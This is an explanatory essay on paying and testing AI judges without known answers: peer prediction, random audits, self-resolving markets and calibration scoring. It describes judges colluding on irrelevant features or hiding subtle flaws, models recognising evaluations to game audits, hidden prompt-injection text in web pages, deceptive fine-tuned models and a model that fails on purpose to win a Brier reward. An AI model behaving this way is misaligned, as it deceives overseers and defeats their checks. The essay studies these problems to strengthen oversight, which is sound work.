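| Two judges that | Part due to the truth | Part due to anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Are 90% accurate, with independent errors | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| Are always right | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Are 90% accurate and make the same errors | 0.205 | 0.180 | 0.385 |
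| Report whether the patch is long | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If errors are independent, $c$ is zero and a judge's pay is proportional to its own truth-tracking score, as long as its colleague's score is positive. The company can then rank judges by $T$ without knowing any of the answers. But if errors aren't independent, two copies of a judge that is wrong about ten patches can earn more than two judges that are never wrong.

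Shared blind spots are worse still, because a judge can earn less by reporting flaws that the others miss. Suppose 10 of the 20 flaws are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the other judges find only the obvious ones. A judge that finds all 20 earns 0.16 on average if it reports them all and 0.18 if it conceals the subtle ones, so the company pays more for hiding the flaws it most needs to hear about.

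Gao and colleagues prove that the length problem has no general solution when payments are computed from the reports alone, without prior knowledge of how the judges' findings are distributed. If judges can also see some easy, irrelevant feature, no such scheme can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, because the scorer cannot tell which feature the reports describe. Their examples are students who grade essays by length or grammar and reviewers who rate a restaurant by its decor. Shnayder and colleagues accept the point and say correlated agreement is safe when honest reports earn more than reports of any other feature could. For the patches, even perfect judges would fail this test if the other feature appeared in between 20% and 80% of patches.

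Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted judges can discourage laziness. If there is any chance that a judge's colleague always works honestly, always saying "safe" stops being an equilibrium, because it earns nothing and honest work earns something. Stopping judges from reporting length takes many more trusted judges. If the trusted judges are 90% accurate, everyone else can keep reporting length unless their colleague is a trusted judge more than about 56% of the time. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with those of trusted evaluators and dropping peer prediction altogether.

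It is unclear whether real people find these more profitable equilibria. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. According to Shnayder and colleagues, one of the experiments without collusion offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to coordinate on one.

### Choosing sources for a summary

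Search engines that summarise web pages with a language model face much the same problem as the company. They can't check every claim, and a page's author may want to mislead them. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) imagine someone asking what to do in Paris today. Three pages warn of severe weather, and two others promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to ignore everything else.

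Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, scores each page before using it in the final summary. To score one page, a language model drafts a summary from all the other pages and splits it into individual claims. A model then records whether each page supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The page's score is its agreement with the other pages on the same claim minus its agreement with them across different claims. The system drops pages that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest, so the reward is inclusion in the summary instead of money.

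Leaving out the page being scored stops its author from choosing the claims that will decide its score. Hidden instructions also become less useful, because the score depends only on the page's position on claims that came from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues derive an expected score against another page of

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\,T_1T_2,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the shares of claims that the two pages address. As the number of claims grows, a truthful page does at least as well as any other and strictly better than one whose claims don't depend on the facts, provided that the threshold is low enough. In their experiments, the method made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than approaches based on majority agreement or on a language model's own judgement.

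The formula has no $c$ because Jiang and colleagues assume that pages err independently once the truth is fixed. But web pages often copy each other. If four sites reprint the same mistaken news report, they will support each other's claims, and the one page with a correction will score badly. The only page to report something true also gets no credit for it, because the claims used to score a page come only from the other pages.

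### Language models that help predict each other

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, applies peer prediction to whole written answers. Several language models, the *participants*, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the *source*, whose answer the method is scoring, and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, tries to predict the target's answer, with and without seeing the source's answer. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source earns

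$$\log \Pr_{\text{expert}}(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr_{\text{expert}}(A_t).$$

If the expert gave the target's answer a probability of 2% before seeing the source's answer and 8% afterwards, the source earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A participant's total is the sum of these amounts over all targets and experts. The expert can also earn a score under the logarithmic rule.

The prompt gives the expert three earlier questions with the answers of both participants, called Alice and Bob. It then gives a new question with Alice's answer, and the software computes the probability that the expert would write Bob's exact answer. Most answers were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so the reasoning affects this probability much more than the conclusion does.

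If the expert's probabilities are right, a source's average score against a target is the mutual information between their answers, which rewriting can't increase. This is the main step in proving that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium pays any participant more. The proof requires the shared prior probabilities. A second theorem doesn't, provided there are many participants and experts and their priors are drawn independently from one population. It guarantees that a participant can gain very little by being dishonest alone, but not that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium.

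Both theorems define a dishonest answer as a transformation of the model's honest answer. Reporting the length of a patch isn't a transformation of an opinion about its safety, so the theorems don't cover it. For the patches, two honest judges with 90% accuracy would each earn 0.13 under this score, while two judges that report length would each earn 0.69.

One advantage of the score over payments for matching answers is that a source can earn points by explaining where others go wrong. If the judge that finds subtle flaws its colleagues miss can say only "safe" or "unsafe", it earns 0.19 for honesty and 0.33 for concealing those flaws. If it can write "unsafe, because of a subtle flaw", an expert that knows the colleagues' habits will predict that they say "safe", and honesty also earns 0.33. Qiu, Carroll and Allen similarly argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess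 where others will make mistakes. But the expert has to know about the colleagues' blind spot, and a weak expert may not.

To test whether the score could train a model, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, making the answer with the higher peer-prediction score more likely, with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on marks from a 7-billion-parameter model that graded the answers directly. The answers in the pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so agreement with the majority was already a good guide to honesty.

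### Whether weak experts do better

Qiu, Carroll and Allen claim that peer prediction gets better at detecting deception as the participants become more capable than the expert. They compare the expert with a juror who hears an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the informant more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so a lie does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and reduces the liar's reward more. In their tests, models that graded answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

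The paper's detailed results support the claim only for small experts. The table shows how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a copy told to deceive, where guessing would give 50%. The participants are all Qwen2.5 models, which are now outdated.

| Size of expert | 1.5B participants | 3B participants | 7B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36B | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| 0.5B | 74% | 76% | 80% |
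| 1.5B | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| 3B | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| 7B | 81% | 75% | 74% |

As participants got larger, detection generally improved for the three smallest experts but got worse for the two largest. The 3B expert favoured the deceptive copy of the 7B model more often than the honest one. The best result came from an expert almost five times the size of the participants.

With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception lowered a copy's score when it was the only deceptive one, but raised it when two or three were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a deceptive copy would on the whole have scored higher by switching to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems don't cover groups of models that deceive together, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe collusion as an open problem.

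They also considered whether the method might simply reward similarity to an honest majority. Small experts again did well when the test was repeated with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families. They also did well with a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, without any instruction to deceive.

These are useful tests of deliberate lying, but much weaker tests of errors that models share. A model told to give a false answer can choose among many, so two such models will often give different answers, while honest models will often agree on the truth. But models trained on much of the same text may share a misconception. They would then report it honestly, their answers would help predict each other, and each would score well despite being wrong.

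Comparing the scores with known answers comes closer to testing this. Averaged by subject, scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could explain the poor results, but so could greater differences in the models' expectations. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that such differences also made deception harder to detect outside science.

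For individual answers, the correlation with correctness depended on the expert:

| Size of expert or grader | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu, Carroll and Allen point out that such figures are bound to be low when one of the two quantities is either right or wrong. That doesn't explain why they turn negative with the 7B expert, where answers with higher scores were less likely to be correct. An expert about as capable as the participants may find correct answers easy to predict without the source, so the source would improve its predictions little.

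A developer therefore has to choose the expert carefully, and neither the theorems nor the scores show which one to use. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best.

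## Testing judges on questions with known answers

Known answers can help a developer choose an expert for peer prediction. They also let a company pay judges for being right, and a few may be enough to influence all of a judge's answers.

### How many answers to check

Even rare random audits reward honest answers, but this assumes the judge already has an opinion. Forming one takes work, and very rare audits may not make that work worthwhile.

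Suppose half of the patches in a new batch have a flaw, so that a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Reading the code costs the judge one dollar's worth of effort per patch and raises its accuracy to 90%. The company audits each patch with probability $q$ and pays a bonus $B$ if the audit confirms the judge's answer. An unaudited answer earns a fixed fee, whatever it says. If $c$ is the cost of effort and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the judge's accuracy with and without it, reading the code earns $qBa_1 - c$ from audits and guessing earns $qBa_0$. Reading therefore pays if

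$$q\,B\,(a_1 - a_0) \ge c.$$

With a bonus of 25 dollars, the extra accuracy is worth $25 \times 0.4 = 10$ dollars on a patch that the engineers are certain to audit, so they need to audit one patch in ten.

With a bonus of 250 dollars, the company would need to audit only one patch in a hundred. It would still pay an average of 2.25 dollars per patch, but a judge's income from 100 patches would depend on about one audit. People who dislike risk may turn down such work, and the judge also has to believe the company will pay.

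The condition is harder to meet when guessing is easy. In the original batch, 80 of the 100 patches were safe, so a judge that always says "safe" is right 80% of the time. Reading the code adds only 10 percentage points, so the engineers would have to audit 40% of the patches. A better bonus formula reduces the number of audits needed. Gao and colleagues use a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment that compares the judge's answers with audit results instead of a colleague's answers. Always saying "safe" then earns nothing on average, while a judge with 90% accuracy earns 0.256 points. At 25 dollars a point, auditing 16% of the patches is enough.

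Difficult patches need more audits. If reading a patch costs three dollars and raises accuracy by only 20 percentage points, the engineers have to audit 60% of such patches. If a judge learns that the engineers audit 10% of all patches, it will read the easy ones and guess about the difficult ones.

### Keeping audits unpredictable

The condition has to hold for every patch, given everything the judge can see about it. If the engineers never audit patches longer than 1,000 lines and the judge notices, $q$ is zero for those patches and no bonus is large enough to satisfy the condition. The simplest precaution is to collect all the answers first and then pick which patches to audit at random.

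Planting patches whose status the engineers already know is riskier, because a judge may recognise them. Suppose the company hides 10 such patches among 90 others and the judge spots eight of them. Only two of the remaining 92 patches are tests, so reading all 92 is no longer worth the effort. The judge reads the eight and guesses about the rest. On average, it gets 8.2 of the 10 test patches right but only half of the other 90.

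Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, and many resemble published exams. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and co-authors showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models may well be better at this.

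Auditing real patches after the judge has answered avoids the problem, because the judge can't tell which patches will be audited. This only works if the company uses the judge's answers during the test the same way it would outside it. A trial run that the judge can recognize as a trial has the same problem as a planted question.

### Whether comparing judges saves audits

Most answers go unaudited, and the company can either pay a fixed fee for them or base the payment on a comparison with other judges' answers. Gao and colleagues found that using the comparison can require more audits than paying the fixed fee. In their model, judges can either work to learn something useful or report an irrelevant feature that they all see without effort, such as patch length.

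Suppose again that half of the patches are long, whether or not they have a flaw. The company keeps the 25-dollar bonus for audited answers and also pays five dollars when an unaudited answer matches a colleague's. If all the judges report length, they always match, and each earns $12.5q + 5(1-q)$ per patch. If they all read the code, they match 82% of the time, and each earns $22.5q + 4.1(1-q) - 1$. Reading the code pays more only if the engineers audit at least 17% of the patches.

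Even then, reporting length remains an equilibrium. A judge that reads the code while the others report length matches them only half the time, so the engineers have to audit 28% of answers before it gains by switching. With a fixed fee for unaudited answers, 10% was enough, whatever the other judges did. Payments for agreement reward a judge for doing what the others do, so when the others report length, audits have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading the code.

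Gao and colleagues set a demanding standard for peer prediction in this comparison. They require honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, because they doubt that judges will otherwise choose it. If the company would accept honesty as one equilibrium among several, the five-dollar payment achieves that with no audits. Gao and colleagues also assume that the company wants as few audits as possible and doesn't care how much it pays judges. That assumption suits a course that rewards judges with marks better than a company that pays them money.

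Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion. They point out that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus would reduce the number of audits. Gao and colleagues also add up payments question by question, although prizes for rank can motivate effort for less money. The theorem also covers only schemes in which laziness would pay better than honesty if effort were free and nobody audited anything. By Xu and colleagues' measure, such schemes are equivalent to zero audits.

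That measure is the share of answers a company would have to audit to motivate judges as well as a given peer prediction scheme does. In a simulation, 50 judges each labelled 50 items, with error rates taken from real crowd workers, and were paid by how many colleagues they outscored. When judges worked fairly hard, simple output agreement motivated them as well as auditing more than 60% of the answers would, and correlated agreement as well as auditing slightly less than 50%. Both schemes were equivalent to much less auditing when judges made little effort, because each judge's score then depended on colleagues' careless answers.

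These figures assume that judges report what they find and make independent errors, so they don't account for the problem with length. Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals that are easy to observe could still be a strong objection in practice. They give the example of people who label chatbot replies, who can judge how authoritative a reply sounds more easily than whether it is true. The same concern applies to a company whose judges are language models with similar training, so it would be unwise to cut its audits based on the simulation.

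An experiment with people also supports using questions with known answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this research, describes how Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Participants could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles from the true box. Those whose reward depended on the right answer did the most tasks. Those whose reward depended on other participants' answers did fewer, but more than those who got no reward for their answers.

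In peer grading, where students mark each other's work, staff can combine the two methods by arranging the students in layers. In a scheme by de Alfaro and co-authors, staff check the top layer's grading, and students in each lower layer earn marks for agreeing with the layer above. The checks give the top layer a reason to grade carefully, which gives the second layer a reason to do the same, and so on down. A few checks can then motivate a large class. But if staff consistently overlook something, students in every layer have a reason to overlook it too.

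### What a hundred audits reveal

Besides motivating a judge, audits measure its accuracy. Suppose engineers audit 100 patches at random and the judge is right about 90 of them. Its long-run accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. If $\hat a$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of audits, a standard 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

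which gives roughly 83% to 94%. Four times as many audits, with the same accuracy, would narrow this to about 87% to 93%.

The company learns less about rare cases. If only 20 of the 100 patches have a flaw and the judge catches 18 of them, the interval for the share of flaws it catches runs from 70% to 97%. A judge that gets every audit right may still make errors later. One that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 audits right, and it would make around 300 errors in 10,000 patches.

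Choosing the highest scorer from many judges makes the winner's measured accuracy too high. If 20 judges are all 85% accurate, the highest scorer will get about 91 of 100 audits right on average, by luck. The company should test the winner on new patches before relying on its score.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

All these intervals apply only to patches like the ones the engineers audited. Suppose the engineers can settle 80 of every 100 patches, while the other 20 involve cryptography they don't understand. A judge with 90% accuracy on the 80 could be right about anywhere from 72% to 92% of all the patches, depending on how it does on the other 20. Auditing more patches of the kind the engineers can settle would not narrow that range.

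To narrow it, the company has to assume something about how the two groups compare. Questions are often uncheckable because they are difficult, and a judge may find them difficult too, so assuming similar accuracy on both groups could be wrong. A judge that learned from the engineers' verdicts might also have learned to predict those verdicts, as in Friedl and colleagues' example. It would then pass every audit while missing the flaws the engineers miss.

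One way to study the gap is to treat some checkable questions as uncheckable. The company could let junior engineers supervise a judge on cryptographic patches, then ask a cryptographer how well they did. Anthropic's 2022 paper on scalable oversight used this design with exam and reading questions. People who couldn't reliably answer the questions worked with a language model, and the researchers compared the results with the known answers. The company could also sort its audits by difficulty. If accuracy falls from 97% on easy patches to 93% and then 80% on harder ones, it should expect lower accuracy still on patches too difficult to audit. This trend is useful evidence, but the company can learn little from it about a type of flaw that none of the audits includes.

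### Answers that arrive late or cost more

Sometimes the company can't check an answer today but could next year. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests language models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Waiting for the outcome means that a model can't have memorised it, provided the event happens after the model's training data ends, and that the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The paper scores the models' probabilities rather than their trading profits, because profits also depend on timing, the size of bets and attitudes to risk.

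The drawback is the delay. By the time a year's worth of flaws has been discovered, the company may have replaced the judge, so the result would apply to a model it no longer uses.

A slow review by an outside specialist may be quicker. Specialists make mistakes, but the company can allow for them if the mistakes are independent of the judge's. For a yes-or-no question, if the specialist is right with probability $e$ and the judge with probability $a$, they agree with probability

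$$(1-e) + (2e-1)\,a.$$

A specialist with 90% accuracy therefore reduces the reward for effort to 80% of its previous value, and the company has to check 12.5% of the answers instead of 10%. The same formula corrects the measured accuracy. A judge that agrees with this specialist 82% of the time is right 90% of the time. If the judge and the specialist tend to make the same mistakes, the corrected figure is too high.

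### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a later forecast as a substitute for the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever it knows and states a new probability. The market has a small, fixed chance of closing after each forecast. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns.

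Let $q_t$ be a forecaster's probability that a patch is safe, $q_{t-1}$ the one before it and $r$ the final one. The forecaster earns

$$r \ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose a judge finds a suspicious line and lowers the probability from 80% to 50%. If later judges also find problems and the final forecast is 30%, the first judge earns 0.50 points. If they instead find an innocent explanation and the final forecast is 90%, the first judge loses 0.33 points.

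Basing the payment on the next forecast would tempt a judge to exaggerate. The next judge would believe the exaggeration and move its forecast in the same direction, and two confident forecasts that agree pay better than two hesitant ones. The flat fee prevents this by guaranteeing a minimum number of forecasts between any scored judge and the final one. Each adds independent evidence, so an early exaggeration affects the result less and less. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough of these forecasts, honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the first forecast, the repetition earns nothing because nobody improves on anyone else.

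The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same prior probabilities, each know at least a little, and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Judges that share a misconception break the independence assumption, and scoring them against the final forecast will then reward the misconception. The model also leaves out the effort that forecasting takes. A company with a few trusted reviewers could place them at the end of the market, where their outside knowledge would have the most influence.

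Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* discusses two experiments with simpler markets that pay according to the closing price. In 2020, Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and found that a market that settled on its own closing price was as accurate as one that settled on the truth. However, many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have noticed the difference. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, Slamka and co-authors found three self-settling designs slightly less accurate than an ordinary market. Those three did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the experiment shows little about how such a market could perform with well-informed traders.

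### Bets on what reviewers would say

Barstad's scheme for scoring arguments needs accurate predictions of how people would review each step. He proposes to get them from contests he calls *Bayes-games*, in which AI systems bet against each other on what human reviewers would answer. The scoring rewards correct bets more when they are confident, and heavily penalises overconfidence.

The operators can settle a bet by showing the argument to a reviewer. Because Barstad wants people to see few of these arguments, many bets would never be tested, and he accepts that the systems might be able to guess which ones. If a bet is certain not to be tested, $q$ is zero, and the audit condition implies that a system gains nothing by predicting carefully.

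Barstad suggests favouring short prediction programs, as he does for scoring functions, because a program that is honest only in tested cases needs extra code to detect those cases. But if reviewers would react differently to the arguments that are too dangerous to show them, the accurate program is the longer one.

He also suggests rehearsing on harmless questions, such as how simulated objects behave. The operators would first settle bets on only some of the questions, then check whether the winning programs also predict the answers to the rest. Success would show that the method can carry over from tested to untested questions. It would be weaker evidence about how the method handles manipulative arguments, which are unlike anything in the rehearsal.

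### Expertise without answers

If nobody has any answers at all, a company can still ask whether a judge behaves like an expert. An expert should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case seen twice. The statistician William Cochran proposed a ratio of this kind in 1943 for comparing measurement scales, and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau later applied it to people. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index* is

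$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

Suppose a judge rates each of $k$ patches $n$ times. Let $m_i$ be its average rating for patch $i$, $m$ its average over all patches and $r_{ij}$ its $j$-th rating of patch $i$. Then

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n\sum_i (m_i - m)^2}{k-1}, \qquad \text{inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (r_{ij} - m_i)^2}{k(n-1)}.$$

A judge that rates patches at random will have an index of around 1. Here two judges rate the risk of four patches from 0 to 100, twice each:

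| Patch | Real status | Judge that reads the code | Judge that goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lines | Safe | 20, 30 | 10, 12 |
| 200 lines | Flawed | 80, 60 | 38, 40 |
| 500 lines | Flawed | 90, 70 | 60, 62 |
| 900 lines | Safe | 10, 30 | 88, 90 |
| **CWS index** | | **11.6** | **1,095** |

The judge that reads the code rates every flawed patch higher than every safe one. The judge that goes by length gives both kinds an average of 50, so its ratings don't indicate whether a patch is safe. The length judge's index is nearly a hundred times higher than the code-reading judge's because length is easy to measure and never changes.

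A very low index is more informative than a high one. If the patches really differ in risk but a judge's ratings of one patch vary as much as its ratings of different patches, the ratings can't be much use. For a language model, though, even a low index depends on the settings, because a developer can often make the model repeat its answers exactly. This reduces the inconsistency to zero and makes the index infinite, whatever the ratings mean.

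The index is more useful if the repeated cases differ slightly. The company could add blank lines and comments to each patch before the second rating. The judge that goes by length would then change its ratings, and its inconsistency would rise. But the company has to know that length is irrelevant to run this test, and a judge that relies on some other irrelevant feature would still pass.

### Tests of model judges

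Developers who use a language model to compare two answers often test whether it gives the same verdict when the answers are swapped. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this test on chatbot replies. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and an early version of Claude 24%. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 also agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Neither test measures correctness, because the first compares a model's verdicts only with each other and the second compares them with people's preferences.

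*JudgeBench* (Tan and co-authors, 2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each pair, one answer is objectively right and the other wrong. GPT-4o chose the right answer about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing, and o1-preview about 75%. Both models are now outdated, so the figures are a poor guide to today's judges. But they show that a model can agree with people about which reply is better and still be bad at telling which is correct.

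A developer can get both measurements from one test by asking about every pair in both orders. Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same, and $a$ the judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders. When the verdict changes, exactly one of the two answers is right. The judge is therefore right in both orders on a share

$$a - \frac{1-s}{2}$$

of the pairs and wrong in both on a share $\frac{1+s}{2} - a$. If it keeps its verdict 80% of the time and is 60% accurate, it is right both times on 50% of the pairs and wrong both times on 30%.

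Suppose the developer then trains this judge to ignore the order but teaches it nothing else. Its verdict no longer changes when the order is swapped, but its accuracy stays at 60%, so it is now wrong in both orders on 40% of the pairs. The developer can also no longer use changes of verdict to identify some of the cases where the judge is uncertain.

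## Testing whether judges know what they can answer

A judge with 60% accuracy would be far more useful if it could identify which of its answers were likely to be right. The company could rely on those answers and give the remaining questions to its engineers. Identifying them is a weaker requirement than being right every time, and a judge can meet it by declining some questions or by stating its confidence in each answer.

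### A price for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A judge that thinks its answer is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - k(1-p)$$

points from answering. This is more than zero if $p > k/(k+1)$. If the company wants answers only when the judge is more than $t$ confident, it sets $k/(k+1) = t$, which gives a penalty of

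$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A judge that is 90% sure expects $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ points from answering. One that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ points and scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

A threshold of 75% is too low for the company's patches, because 80 of the 100 are safe. A judge that knows only this would be 80% sure that each patch is safe, so it would call them all safe and earn $80 - 60 = 20$ points. At a threshold of 90%, with a penalty of 9, the same judge would decline every patch. The judge with the scanner would answer "safe" for the 74 patches that pass, of which 72 are safe, and earn $72 - 18 = 54$ points. It would decline the flagged patches, which contain most of the flaws, and the engineers could examine them.

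Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this scoring for tests of language models. They want each question to state the threshold, as some school exams state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise a model has no way of knowing whether 70% confidence is enough, and the model that does best under one hidden penalty may do badly under another. If the threshold is explicit, a single policy is best for every threshold, which is to answer whenever confidence exceeds it. A tester can check for this by varying $t$ and counting right and wrong answers at each level. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

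They mainly complain that most tests set the penalty for wrong answers to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 30, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 3 right. The second model wins with 73 points to the first's 70. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the second model would score −8 and the first would still score 70.

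Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patches pass tests. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers who train and choose models for high scores on such benchmarks will tend to favour models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

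Their proof shows that guessing is the best policy under these tests, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from the tests. They also give a cause of wrong answers that has nothing to do with test scores. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even when that text contains no mistakes.

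*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. By then some newer tests penalized errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives a model a positive score only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Only three of the 36 models tested were right more often than they were wrong, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. All but one of the 36 attempted at least 65% of the questions.

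*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, using a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so it measures how cautious they are by default rather than whether they can follow a stated threshold. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), the older tests MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no credit for declining to answer. Developers also train models on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, so its scoring can shape a model directly.

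Results from *KGHaluBench* (2026), another factual test, show that models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and declined almost none. On the same test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* counts this as a fault because it makes a model less useful. Whether it is a fault depends on the threshold and on how many of the declined questions the models would have got right.

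### The judge that fails on purpose

When a judge declines a question, this shows only that its confidence is below the threshold. The company may want a higher threshold for a patch to its payment system than for a patch to its help pages, so it can instead ask the judge for the probability that its answer is right. It can then score that probability with the Brier rule, which rewards an honest one.

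Scoring only self-assessment works badly, because a judge then does best by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Suppose a program crashes, the company asks which line is responsible, and the judge is 60% sure that it is line 212. If the judge names line 212 and states 60% confidence, its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it names a blank line and states 0% confidence, its loss is certain to be zero.

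In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a language model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier loss as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier loss was also zero, the best possible score.

Their repair is to reward correctness as well. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The judge earns

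$$x - (q-x)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier loss is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The judge gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by stating $q = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the judge also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Naming line 212 with 60% confidence now scores 0.36 on average, while naming the blank line still scores 0.

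The combined score is closely related to the "I don't know" rule. Suppose a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, which keeps the threshold at $t$. The company draws $t$ at random between 0 and 100%, and counts the judge as having answered only if $q$ is higher. The judge's average score is then

$$\int_0^q (x-t)\,dt = qx - \tfrac12 q^2,$$

which is exactly half the combined score. A judge that exaggerates its confidence ends up answering at thresholds where it would have preferred to decline.

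Correctness has to carry enough weight. If a right answer earned only half a point, the expected reward for an honest judge would be $p^2 - p/2$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 50%. The judge would then fail on purpose whenever a question was hard. With the logarithmic rule in place of the Brier loss, a full point isn't enough either:

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus logarithmic loss |
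|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a judge can expect a higher score from failing deliberately than from an honest attempt unless it is at least about 65% sure of its answer. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is bounded, as the Brier rule is, a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail deliberately.

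In an artificial task, a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to either predict the next draw or answer −1 with 0% confidence. After training with the logarithmic rule, it answered −1 almost every time, whereas with the Brier rule it kept trying to predict the draw and was right 34.4% of the time. On realistic questions about short texts, however, the model trained with the logarithmic rule didn't fall back on wrong answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. This may be because the model rarely tried a deliberately wrong answer on those questions, so training had little opportunity to reinforce that behaviour.

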